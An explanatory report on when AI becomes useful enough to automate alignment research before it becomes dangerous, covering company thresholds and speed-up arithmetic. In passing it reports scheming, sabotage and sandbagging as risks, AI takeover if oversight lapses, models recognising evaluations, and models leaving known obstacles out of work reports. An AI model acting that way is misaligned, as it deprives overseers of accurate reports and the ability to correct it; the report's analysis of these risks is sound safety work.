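# Defining when AI is useful enough for alignment research, given the time left before dangerous capability

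## The plan, the window and the two thresholds

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. It includes finding training methods that make a model less likely to deceive its users, designing tests to catch deception, and studying what goes on inside a model. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Several AI companies now plan to give AI systems a large share of it, hoping that each generation of systems will help make the next, more powerful one safe.

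The main reason for the plan is that human researchers may be too few and too slow. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that working out how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts) safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, and that developers may have to do it quickly. In his worst case, AI systems greatly speed up AI development while safety work still depends on people. Those people then run out of time unless little work remains or developers deliberately hold back AI development.

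Carlsmith also argues that the plan's target is easier to reach than it might seem. He borrows the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and uses it for AI that safely does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, but weaker systems plausibly would too, so an alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP first and use its help to finish. A sceptic can reply that nearly all of the difficulty lies in building the MVP, so building it first would help little. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own.

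### How the hand-off would work

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a version of the plan that starts with AI agents that can do empirical alignment work: writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and probing models for weaknesses. Developers then confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Carlsmith would first use such agents on research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. Much of that research would go into better ways of evaluating AI work, which would make it safer to automate research on more conceptual questions, where people rely mostly on their own judgement.

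In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, said that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain some form of this idea. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the episode, the companies plan to redirect a substantial amount of AI labour from further acceleration to protective work when AI starts to automate AI research and development. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's former "superalignment" team, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power.

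Small versions already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and set them to fix one known failure at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The researchers judged each fix by benchmarks chosen in advance and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general capability. The paper gives this reliance on benchmarks as one reason the task is comparatively safe to automate. The same reliance makes success here weak evidence about the parts of alignment research that have no benchmark.

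People often call the whole plan a "hand-off", but Carlsmith uses that word only for a later stage, when humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. An alignment MVP can still depend on human supervision. For example, people might review the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything slows developers' progress, but that if they stop checking before they have good grounds for trust, they give the AI systems the power to take over.

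### Two thresholds and the time between them

The plan depends on which of two thresholds AI reaches first and how much time separates them. The *usefulness threshold* is the point at which AI helps alignment research enough to change what developers should do. The *danger threshold* is the point at which an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe despite the precautions in place. The *window* is the time between the two thresholds.

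Suppose that one January a company's models start to make its alignment researchers four times as fast, so the company reorganises its safety work around AI. Suppose also that a model able to seize control despite the company's safeguards will arrive the following January. The window is twelve months long, and in that time the researchers can do work that would take four years at today's pace. If three years of work remain, they finish with three months to spare, but if ten years remain, the same speedup leaves six years of work undone when they reach the danger threshold.

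Carlsmith argues that there will probably be a window, though this is not obvious. He expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top humans, not least because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody would probably have AI capable of the work for some period before a loss of control. Strictly, the argument shows only that the useful ability should arrive no later than the dangerous one. For the window to have any real length, capabilities must also grow gradually enough that the useful ability arrives well before the dangerous one.

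Even AI that could do the research might not do it for its developers. A scheming model might sabotage its work or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model with no such motives might still fall short if its developers lack the training data, or have not done the tedious engineering, needed to bring out its abilities. Any of these problems would delay the usefulness threshold without delaying the danger threshold.

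Cotra described two futures to 80,000 Hours in which the window is too short to use or never opens. In one, AI passes some threshold of generality and becomes wildly superintelligent within days or weeks, probably before anyone notices. In the other, AI systems become extraordinarily good at AI research and development but at nothing else, not even safety research that closely resembles it. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such a narrow system would not be very troubling in itself. Cotra answered that it might find a new architecture or training strategy that leads very quickly to general superintelligence. By then, developers would have spent six months or a year watching AI accelerate without getting any help from it on safety.

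She does not treat this second case as likely, because much of safety research resembles ordinary machine learning research, and her friends who already get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. But she thinks the plan requires a window that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months to a year without an extraordinary slowdown.

### Carlsmith's safety range and sweet spot

In Carlsmith's simple model, each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. As capabilities grow, the developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates its upper limit, and capability restraint (deliberately slowing or stopping capability growth) keeps the frontier below that limit in the meantime. Carlsmith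 compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry toxic slime. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for spotting it, and they need the patience to stand still until the way is clear.

Carlsmith describes an "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a band of capability in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. For alignment research, he adds that the AI must be unable to do catastrophic harm even through options that its own research opens up. He thinks developers might in principle reach this position even with scheming models, if they could verify the work, overcome sandbagging and close off the models' other routes to harm. He calls relying on scheming models this way scary and would treat it as a temporary measure at most.

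The upper edge of the sweet spot depends on precautions. A model could be short of the edge at a company that isolates and monitors it closely, but past it if the company instead gave it free access to the internet and to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Measures outside the company also matter, because an AI needs more capability to do irreversible damage when software and institutions are harder to attack. The definition of the danger threshold therefore refers to precautions, and nobody can determine that threshold from a model's test scores alone.

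Precautions that limit an AI's options raise the capability level at which it could cause a catastrophe. Above that level, a system stays inside the safety range only if it would not use that power, which depends on its motives. Better precautions can therefore delay the day by which developers must solve the alignment problem, but developers who carry on past that day will still need the solution.

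The window is the time the frontier takes to cross the sweet spot, which is a band of capability. A fast-moving frontier could cross even a wide band in weeks. Developers can therefore lengthen the window by widening the band or by crossing it more slowly. Recent proposals for "pacing" AI development take the second approach.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his model leaves a lot out. Capability has many dimensions. Safety is a matter of degree, so a developer has to choose what probability of failure it will accept before it can say where its safety range ends. Having several developers complicates the model further, because each has its own frontier and safety range. A careful company may still be inside its sweet spot when a less careful rival leaves its own. For the world as a whole, the window closes when the first developer crosses the danger threshold.

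### Alignment and capability as a race

One can also think of the problem as a race between capability and alignment, with a different finishing line for each. Capability finishes when someone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe, and alignment finishes when researchers know how to align that system. Alignment has to finish first, and being ahead partway through has no value in itself.

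Finishing the alignment work before AI becomes dangerous is necessary but may not be enough, because AI will keep getting more capable after that point. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, leogao describes how things could then go wrong. In the optimistic story, the first AI able to do any relevant intellectual task as well as the best humans builds and aligns its successor, that successor does the same, and so on up to superintelligence. Like a proof by induction, this requires that the first system be aligned and that every system be able to both build and align the next. leogao expects that some model in the chain will be able to build its successor but not align it.

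The reason leogao gives is that progress on capabilities is easier to verify than progress on alignment. Anyone can test whether a system is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars, and even a system that cheated would need great capability to pass. To test whether it is aligned, people have to tell when it is deceiving them, which gets harder as the system gets smarter. Extra computing power does not obviously help if nobody can recognise good alignment research. One possible solution, in leogao's view, is to demand a property that is stricter than alignment but easier to check, and to spend the extra computing power on achieving it. The argument assumes that very capable AI will arrive soon and look much like current models, which leogao calls a huge assumption. If the worry is right, though, developers must find a method within the window for aligning later systems as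 well as the first dangerous one.

### What the choice of definition changes

All of this suggests that crossing a usefulness threshold matters only if it speeds up alignment research enough to finish the needed work before danger arrives. Carlsmith describes how this could fail: a developer obtains an alignment MVP but lacks the time to do enough research with it before an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capabilities) ends in catastrophe. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that twelve months, which she thinks the default path might allow, is not enough time to get everything in order.

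The word "only" is open to challenge. AI help that is too weak to finish the work might still produce evidence that the problem is hard, which could persuade people to slow down. Carlsmith values automated research partly for this reason. Such help might also improve the precautions and so push the danger threshold back. A defender of the claim can answer that the help matters in these cases because it lengthens the window, so the test is still whether the work gets done in time. But then one has to judge the help by its effect on the window as well as on the speed of research.

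The claim affects how developers should define "useful enough". Under a *fixed definition*, AI is useful enough when it provides a set level of help, such as a tenfold speed-up, regardless of the time left. Under a *relative definition*, it is useful enough when its help is sufficient to finish the outstanding work within the window. The same AI system can meet one definition but not the other.

Funders and researchers can move staff and computing power to automated safety work too early or too late. Carlsmith warns that people who try to automate it too early may waste scarce time on something that the next improvement in capability would have made far more efficient. Cotra said that over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and that in a few years most of it should perhaps buy AI labour instead. She also wants people to specialise now in tasks that AI may be slow to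 take over, such as stockpiling protective equipment. A funder can use a fixed definition to judge when AI labour has become a good purchase, but also needs an estimate of the time left to know which long projects to start beforehand.

The definitions differ more sharply on when to slow down. In the earlier example, the company with ten years of work left and a fourfold speed-up needs two and a half years to finish but has a window of one year, so it is eighteen months short. It has met a fixed definition set at fourfold, but to meet a relative definition it must find more speed, reduce the work or delay the danger. Cotra thinks the plan is compatible with pausing at the brink of an intelligence explosion and hopes that developers would do so. Carlsmith likewise thinks that capability restraint remains extremely important even after developers have automated alignment research.

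Governments and the public also have to decide how far to trust a company that relies on this plan. Carlsmith accepts that the idea of using AI for AI safety could give people an excuse to push ahead with dangerous development and make them complacent about the work humans still have to do. A company that announces a large speed-up in its alignment research has met a fixed definition of "useful enough", if the measurement is sound. To show that it can safely continue, it would also have to say how much work it thinks is left and how long it expects to have.

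## Definitions that fix a level of usefulness

A developer that plans to reorganise its work once AI becomes useful enough has to recognise when that happens. With a fixed definition, the developer decides in advance what will count as useful enough. Companies and forecasters have used definitions based on whether AI can do a particular worker's job, how many times faster it makes research, what share of the work it does, and whether it can take over safety research altogether.

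### Why developers want fixed levels

A company can decide what it will do at a fixed level before it gets there. In December 2023, OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. In August 2026, it explained that it had wanted a guide for identifying progress in capability and then planning what to do as those capabilities emerged.

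OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. At High, a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

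On 7 August 2026, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week in the training workloads that the company analysed, but increases for other models made up about 85% of the fall. OpenAI acted quickly on a level it had fixed beforehand, though the restriction seems to have moved research to other models more than it slowed it down.

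A company can also publicly announce a fixed level of usefulness. Outsiders can later ask whether the company reached that level, even if they disagree about how much time is left before AI becomes dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote several of their levels to warn of AI that speeds up AI research, because capabilities might then grow faster than safeguards. People who hope to automate alignment research can read the same levels as signs of usefulness, if they assume that AI able to do capabilities research can also do a good deal of alignment research.

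### A type of worker

The closest match to this report's subject is the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI's superalignment team set out to build. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and it planned to use the automated researcher to solve them. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

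OpenAI's more recent targets are for systems that do AI research in general. In October 2025, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI doing more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

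OpenAI measured this itself, mostly from records of how its own researchers use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with some independence). By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent might work for hours on something a person would have finished in one hour, or on something no person would have bothered with.

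The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, and it has no minimum success rate or limit on interventions. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI made its announcement on time, but they have to rely on the company's judgement about whether it achieved the goal.

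If that judgement is right, OpenAI's agents can now do substantial pieces of research that someone else has specified. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards this, and that such a system could also be an automated alignment researcher. Alignment is now one use of a more general system, rather than the sole purpose as it was in the 2023 goal.

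OpenAI's framework document of April 2025 also defines the High level for AI self-improvement by comparison with a human worker. A model reaches this level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached this level. In November it judged that its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, did, but that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes Astra's rating from its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI describes Astra there as the first model at this level that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

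OpenAI lists five tests under this heading. They ask a model to

- find out why real OpenAI research experiments failed, from their code and logs;
- write a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip;
- cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy;
- improve an already-trained model at a given task within a fixed budget;
- train models on data from machine learning competitions.

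In thezvi's view, these tests don't give a great picture on their own but are good enough when combined with experience using the model internally. They all concern the engineering of AI systems, and a model that succeeds at them would help an alignment researcher who needs experiments run. They do not test whether the model can tell a good alignment idea from a bad one.

The rating also doesn't show how far a supervisor should rely on the model's reports. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. This is a serious fault in a research assistant, and a model can have it while scoring high on all five tests.

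The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also defines worker-like milestones, such as the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, and uses them mainly to forecast dates.

### A multiplier

Other definitions specify how much AI must speed up research, without referring to a worker. Some forecasts on discussion forums say AI contributes significantly to alignment research when it speeds that research up by more than 3×, and warn that superintelligence would by then be only months or years away. Some forecasters use 10× instead. These multipliers refer to the speed of alignment research itself, but nobody regularly publishes measurements of it. To measure the speed-up, a company would need a unit of alignment progress and would have to know how fast the same researchers would have progressed without AI.

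Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays a role similar to OpenAI's framework, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. The threshold is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress and kept it doubled. The doubling must be attributable to AI, so gains from hiring more people or buying more chips do not count. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

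A company can fall short of this threshold even when many of its staff feel twice as productive. Heavy users of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic estimated their own productivity gains at a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. Even if those estimates were accurate, whole projects may speed up by less, because a researcher who writes code in half the time may still have to wait for computing power or a colleague's review.

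In autumn 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, produced its own estimate. It concluded that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The Macedonian news report *Anthropic шокираше*, from Denar.mk, adds that many uncertainties remain. Anthropic nonetheless judged within days that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Thezvi objects that the company could not say so with confidence after METR's report.

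The estimate's central value is just below two, but its range extends well above that, so Anthropic may be on either side of its own threshold. The estimate also refers to a different internal model from the one behind Mythos 5.2, although thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability. It therefore does not prove that Anthropic was wrong.

Outside checks of this kind depend on what a company is willing to share. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's claims of February 2026, drew partly on a confidential supplement with results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers cannot see that evidence to check METR's conclusions.

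OpenAI uses a larger multiplier for its Critical level of self-improvement. In the April 2025 document, a model reaches that level if it either is a superhuman research scientist or brings about a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at High, one level lower.

### A share of the work

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 AI "collaborates", meaning it can perform large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

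Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly so that outsiders can follow the pace of AI development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company would like other developers to do the same, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

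The index sets no threshold for usefulness, so anyone using it to define one would have to choose a level, such as Claude leading half of the work, and then decide what that level implies for speed.

The link between share and speed is loose. Suppose AI takes over a fraction p of the hours that a research project used to need, and does that part s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The speed-up of the whole project is then

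1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is 0.26 and AI does its part instantly, the project goes only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the work it does not lead, or lower, if people spend a lot of time supervising. We can't tell which from the index, because it records who leads the work and not how long the work takes.

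The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that nobody has accelerated limit the speed of the whole. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude came to produce so much code that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Such bottlenecks help explain how the share of work that Claude leads could rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months while Anthropic still judged its overall speed-up to be less than twofold.

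### Enough ability to take over

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, manage other risks and make the strategic decisions. It argues that if developers plan to do this, it is safest to use AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, its implementation, and strategy.

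Redwood argues against using AIs far more capable than the minimum the job requires, mainly because it expects more capable models to be more likely to scheme. More capable AIs are also harder to control and to oversee on a given task. Developers would gain little speed by waiting for them, because AIs only as capable as top human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people. Smarter AIs might be better at aligning their successors, which Redwood accepts would create a trade-off. But it suspects that extra capability starts to make alignment harder not far above the minimum.

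Redwood's level requires AIs that are skilled at AI research and can also handle messy conceptual problems, anticipate safety issues and make good decisions where feedback is poor or absent. An AI might lead all of Anthropic's research work and still lack these additional abilities. Redwood's AIs would have to manage the strategy as well as the research, whereas Carlsmith's alignment MVP could leave strategy to people.

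Nobody has measured this level, and Redwood is unsure where it lies. For example, the AIs may need to learn new things as well as top human experts do, though Redwood tentatively thinks they don't, because they can make up for slower learning with more data. If they did, AIs that met this requirement would probably be far better than humans in most fields, because they would also have much more data. Developers then couldn't defer to AIs that were only slightly above expert level.

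Testing for the level would also be difficult, because people cannot easily check the work that matters most. Redwood sets aside part of this difficulty by assuming that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently during tests. That assumption is demanding for current models, since OpenAI reports in the GPT-6.2 system card that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

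AIs that reached Redwood's level would not need to be perfectly aligned or wise at the start. Redwood hopes that a good enough first generation would make the next one wiser and better aligned, and so on. Given a good start, Redwood thinks the AIs would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. It also calls deferring to AIs in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer more time. The minimum capability is therefore fixed, but Redwood's estimate of how likely the hand-off is to succeed also depends on the lead time.

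### AI research in general and alignment research

Most of the levels with a current reading cover AI research as a whole.

| Level | Who judges it | Position in late 2026 | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researcher | OpenAI | Team dissolved in 2024 | Alignment research |
| Research intern | OpenAI | Reached in September, by OpenAI's account | AI research |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Target for March 2028 | AI research, including alignment |
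| High self-improvement | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | AI research and engineering |
| Speed-up of 3× or 10× | Nobody regularly | No agreed reading | Alignment research, in some forecasts |
| Sustained twofold acceleration | Anthropic | Not crossed, by Anthropic's account; METR estimates about 1.9× | AI research and development |
| Share that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% in August | AI research and development |
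| Minimum for deference | Nobody yet | No reading | Safety research, implementation and strategy |

A reading for AI research in general is some evidence about alignment research, because much of the daily work is similar. Cotra's observation that her friends in safety research already get large speed-ups fits this. But safety is a small part of what the company-wide figures cover. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. If safety has a similarly small weight in the automation index, it could be far more or far less automated than the company's other research without changing the index much.

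Safety work used about 12% of the computing power in research that AI itself drove. By this measure, AI does not seem less involved in safety work than in other research. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on human expertise.

The two kinds of research may differ in how much they depend on human expertise. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, written for a team that does and funds alignment research, Africa (2026) argues that AI automates a task sooner when people can specify it well, check the result easily and get quick feedback, and when the task has plenty of training data and combines few fields. Running a clearly specified experiment meets these conditions, and in March 2026 Africa expected AI to automate such work almost fully within six to twelve months.

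Africa sees the main bottleneck as turning a vague worry into a precise question before running an experiment. For example, a researcher would need to define deceptive alignment (a model's pretending to share its developers' goals) precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measured the right thing. Africa expected AI to help with this by suggesting ideas, perhaps doubling the speed of the work, but expected no dramatic change within 18 months. AI would help last with deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. If this is right, a company could run its experiments ten times faster while its alignment research sped up far less.

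These are one researcher's predictions, though OpenAI's finding that its agents do very little high-level planning is consistent with them. General measures may also understate the gain. Redwood expects making AIs aligned and effective enough for deference to benefit more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capability research does. If so, plentiful AI labour could accelerate alignment research more than other AI research. To find out, researchers would need tests aimed at the parts of alignment work that Africa considers hardest to automate. Africa described the quantitative evidence on AI's ability to turn concerns into precise questions as thin, and asked readers to point out any good benchmarks.

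## How much speed-up is needed to finish in time

A relative definition of "useful enough" combines the speed-up, the work left and the time left in one condition that can be derived in a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody has good measurements of any of the three, so the worked examples use made-up figures to illustrate the condition.

### The condition for a constant speed-up

Let W be the number of years researchers would need, at today's pace and without AI help, to finish the alignment work that remains when the window opens. Let T be the length of the window in years, and let a be the alignment speed-up, meaning how many times faster alignment research advances with AI help than without it.

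If the speed-up is constant, researchers do a years' worth of work in every calendar year, and a × T years' worth over the whole window. They finish in time if

a × T ≥ W.

Dividing both sides by T gives the smallest constant speed-up that is enough, which is the *required speed-up*:

required speed-up = W / T.

Suppose ten years of work remain. Researchers with 18 months to do it need a speed-up of 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7×. With 12 months they need 10×, and with 6 months they need 20×. If only three years of work remain and they have 18 months, 2× is enough.

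| Outstanding work | 6-month window | 12-month window | 18-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2× | 1× | 0.67× |
| 3 years | 6× | 3× | 2× |
| 10 years | 20× | 10× | 6.7× |
| 30 years | 60× | 30× | 20× |

Suppose a company has fixed its threshold at 10×. That is exactly enough if ten years of work remain and the window lasts a year. If three years of work remain, 10× is more than the company needs for any of these windows, and waiting for it before reorganising the research would waste time. If 30 years remain, the company would still have half the work left at the end of an 18-month window, even if it reached 10× on the first day.

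If the required speed-up is 1× or less, researchers can finish in time without help from AI. Carlsmith says this is possible, since the problem might be easy or dangerous AI might be far off, but he doesn't think anyone can count on either.

A company that knows its speed-up can use the same condition to calculate the time it needs, which is W / a. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* is one of the forecasts that put superintelligence months or years away at a 3× speed-up. That range matters a great deal because, at a constant 3×, researchers would do a year and a half of work in six months, but nine years of work in three years.

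Any time a company spends getting its AI systems ready also uses up part of the window. Suppose it needs three months to build the tools and training environments, and makes little progress on alignment in the meantime. With ten years of work left and an 18-month window, this raises the required speed-up from 6.7× to 8×. If the window is only six months, the same delay doubles the required speed-up from 20× to 40×.

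### What a year of work means

The condition holds only if a and W refer to the same unaided pace of research. Forecasters of AI capabilities have faced the same problem. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how quickly AI would advance from doing all the coding in AI research to superintelligence. It uses a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of research without AI that would achieve as much as one week with it. For the case without AI, it holds the number of human researchers and the supply of hardware fixed.

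Alignment researchers would similarly need to use a fixed baseline, or they might count the same gain twice. Suppose the field hires enough people to work 1.5 times as fast without AI. Ten years of work at the old pace would then take 6.7 years, and the speed-up AI must provide to finish in 18 months would fall from 6.7× to about 4.4×. A company can count the new staff as reducing W or as increasing the overall speed-up, but not both.

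Estimates in years of work should also account for research getting harder as it goes on. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to include this when they estimated how long people would need without AI. They gave a 15% chance that the first AI able to do all the coding would already be as good as the best human AI researchers. Otherwise, they thought people would need about four years to close the gap. Getting from there to AI vastly better than the best researchers would take another 19 years, and getting from that to superintelligence would take 95 more.

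They then divided this work by the speed-up at each stage. At 5×, their figure for AI that does all the coding, four years of work would take almost ten months. At 25×, their figure for AI that matches the best researchers, it would take two months. When they simulated the multiplier rising gradually between those levels, the median was 0.3 years, or a little under four months. Their multipliers later reached 250× and then 2,000×, which reduced more than a century of human research to a median of about one year in their forecast.

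These figures are out of date because the AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), the new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the assumed speed-ups before that point are smaller. The method of estimating how many years the work would take humans alone, then applying a speed-up that changes over time, still works for alignment if someone can supply the inputs.

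Progress is harder to measure in years for alignment than for capabilities. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses recent history to convert technical gains into years of progress. The effective computing power used to train AI, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought counts a tenfold gain in efficiency as one year of progress. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure like this. To say that ten years of alignment work remain, someone has to judge how long today's researchers would take to solve problems they may not yet have stated clearly.

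### When the speed-up grows

AI systems improve during the window, so the speed-up will probably grow. On a graph of the speed-up against time, the area under the curve is the total progress. Researchers finish if that area reaches W by the end of the window:

∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt ≥ W.

If the speed-up is constant, the area is a rectangle with height a and width T, so the condition reduces to the simpler one. When the speed-up varies, researchers need it to average W / T over the window.

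Suppose the speed-up is 2× when the window opens and doubles every six months. After 18 months it has reached 16×.

| Part of the window | Speed-up at start and end | Progress made | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 2× to 4× | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Months 7–12 | 4× to 8× | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Months 13–18 | 8× to 16× | 5.8 years | 10.1 years |

Researchers make about 10.1 years of progress in all. If ten years of work were outstanding, they finish with about two days to spare.

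When a speed-up doubles at regular intervals of d years, the progress over any stretch of time is

d × (speed-up at the end − speed-up at the start) / ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With a doubling time of half a year, this comes to roughly 0.72 years of progress for each point by which the speed-up rises.

The speed-up rises from 2× when the window opens to 10× near the end of month 14. By then, researchers have already made about 5.8 years of progress. A company that waited for 10× before counting AI as useful for alignment would overlook more than half of the work that AI helped it do.

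A company can also finish in time without ever reaching the 10× speed-up it hoped for, or exceed 10× and still not finish. At a constant 6.7×, researchers complete ten years of work in 18 months. If the speed-up is instead 2× for the first 14 months and 20× for the last four, they complete only nine.

In a 2026 forecast of which areas of AI research will first see a 10× speed-up, the author calls that threshold arbitrary and says cumulative progress is what matters. The author chose a single level to make areas easier to compare, and expects roughly the same conclusions for any level between 2× and 30×.

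Other people have roughly estimated the total directly. In a forum debate about whether AI could do enough alignment work in time, one participant guessed that AI able to take over all safety work might arrive in late 2030. In this scenario, AI speeds up safety research by an average of 2.5× in the year before it masters coding and by 4× in the year between then and the takeover of safety work, which gives 6.5 years of progress in two calendar years. The participant also guessed that the AIs might then need the equivalent of another 20 years to find a lasting solution, with over 100,000 of them working in parallel. If they thought 40 times as fast as people, this would take half a year. The participant said the modelling was crude, but the example shows how much progress can come from fairly modest speed-ups before anyone hands over the work.

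The growth rate has a large effect on total progress. Suppose again that the speed-up starts at 2× and the window lasts 18 months. If the speed-up doubles every 12 months instead of every six, researchers make only about 5.3 years of progress. If it doubles every four months, they make nearly 21 years. A company could therefore measure its speed-up accurately when the window opens and still have little idea whether it will finish in time.

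### The last months of the window

When the speed-up is growing, researchers make far more progress at the end of the window than at the beginning. In the example with a six-month doubling time, they make 57% of their progress in the final third. They do about two months' worth of work in the first month and about fifteen months' worth in the last.

If the danger threshold arrives after 12 months instead of 18, the company needs an average speed-up of 10× instead of 6.7× to complete ten years of work. But its actual average falls from 6.7× to 4.3×, because it loses the last six months, when AI would have helped most. It completes 4.3 years of work and leaves 5.7 undone.

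How much progress a company loses by starting late depends on what drives the growth in speed-up. If the speed-up comes entirely from new models that arrive on a fixed schedule, a company that does no alignment research in the first month loses about two months of progress, then works as fast as if it had started on time. But if the speed-up depends on the company's own experience and tools, starting a month late delays all growth in the speed-up by a month. The company then reaches the danger threshold with a speed-up of about 14× instead of 16×, and loses more than a year of progress.

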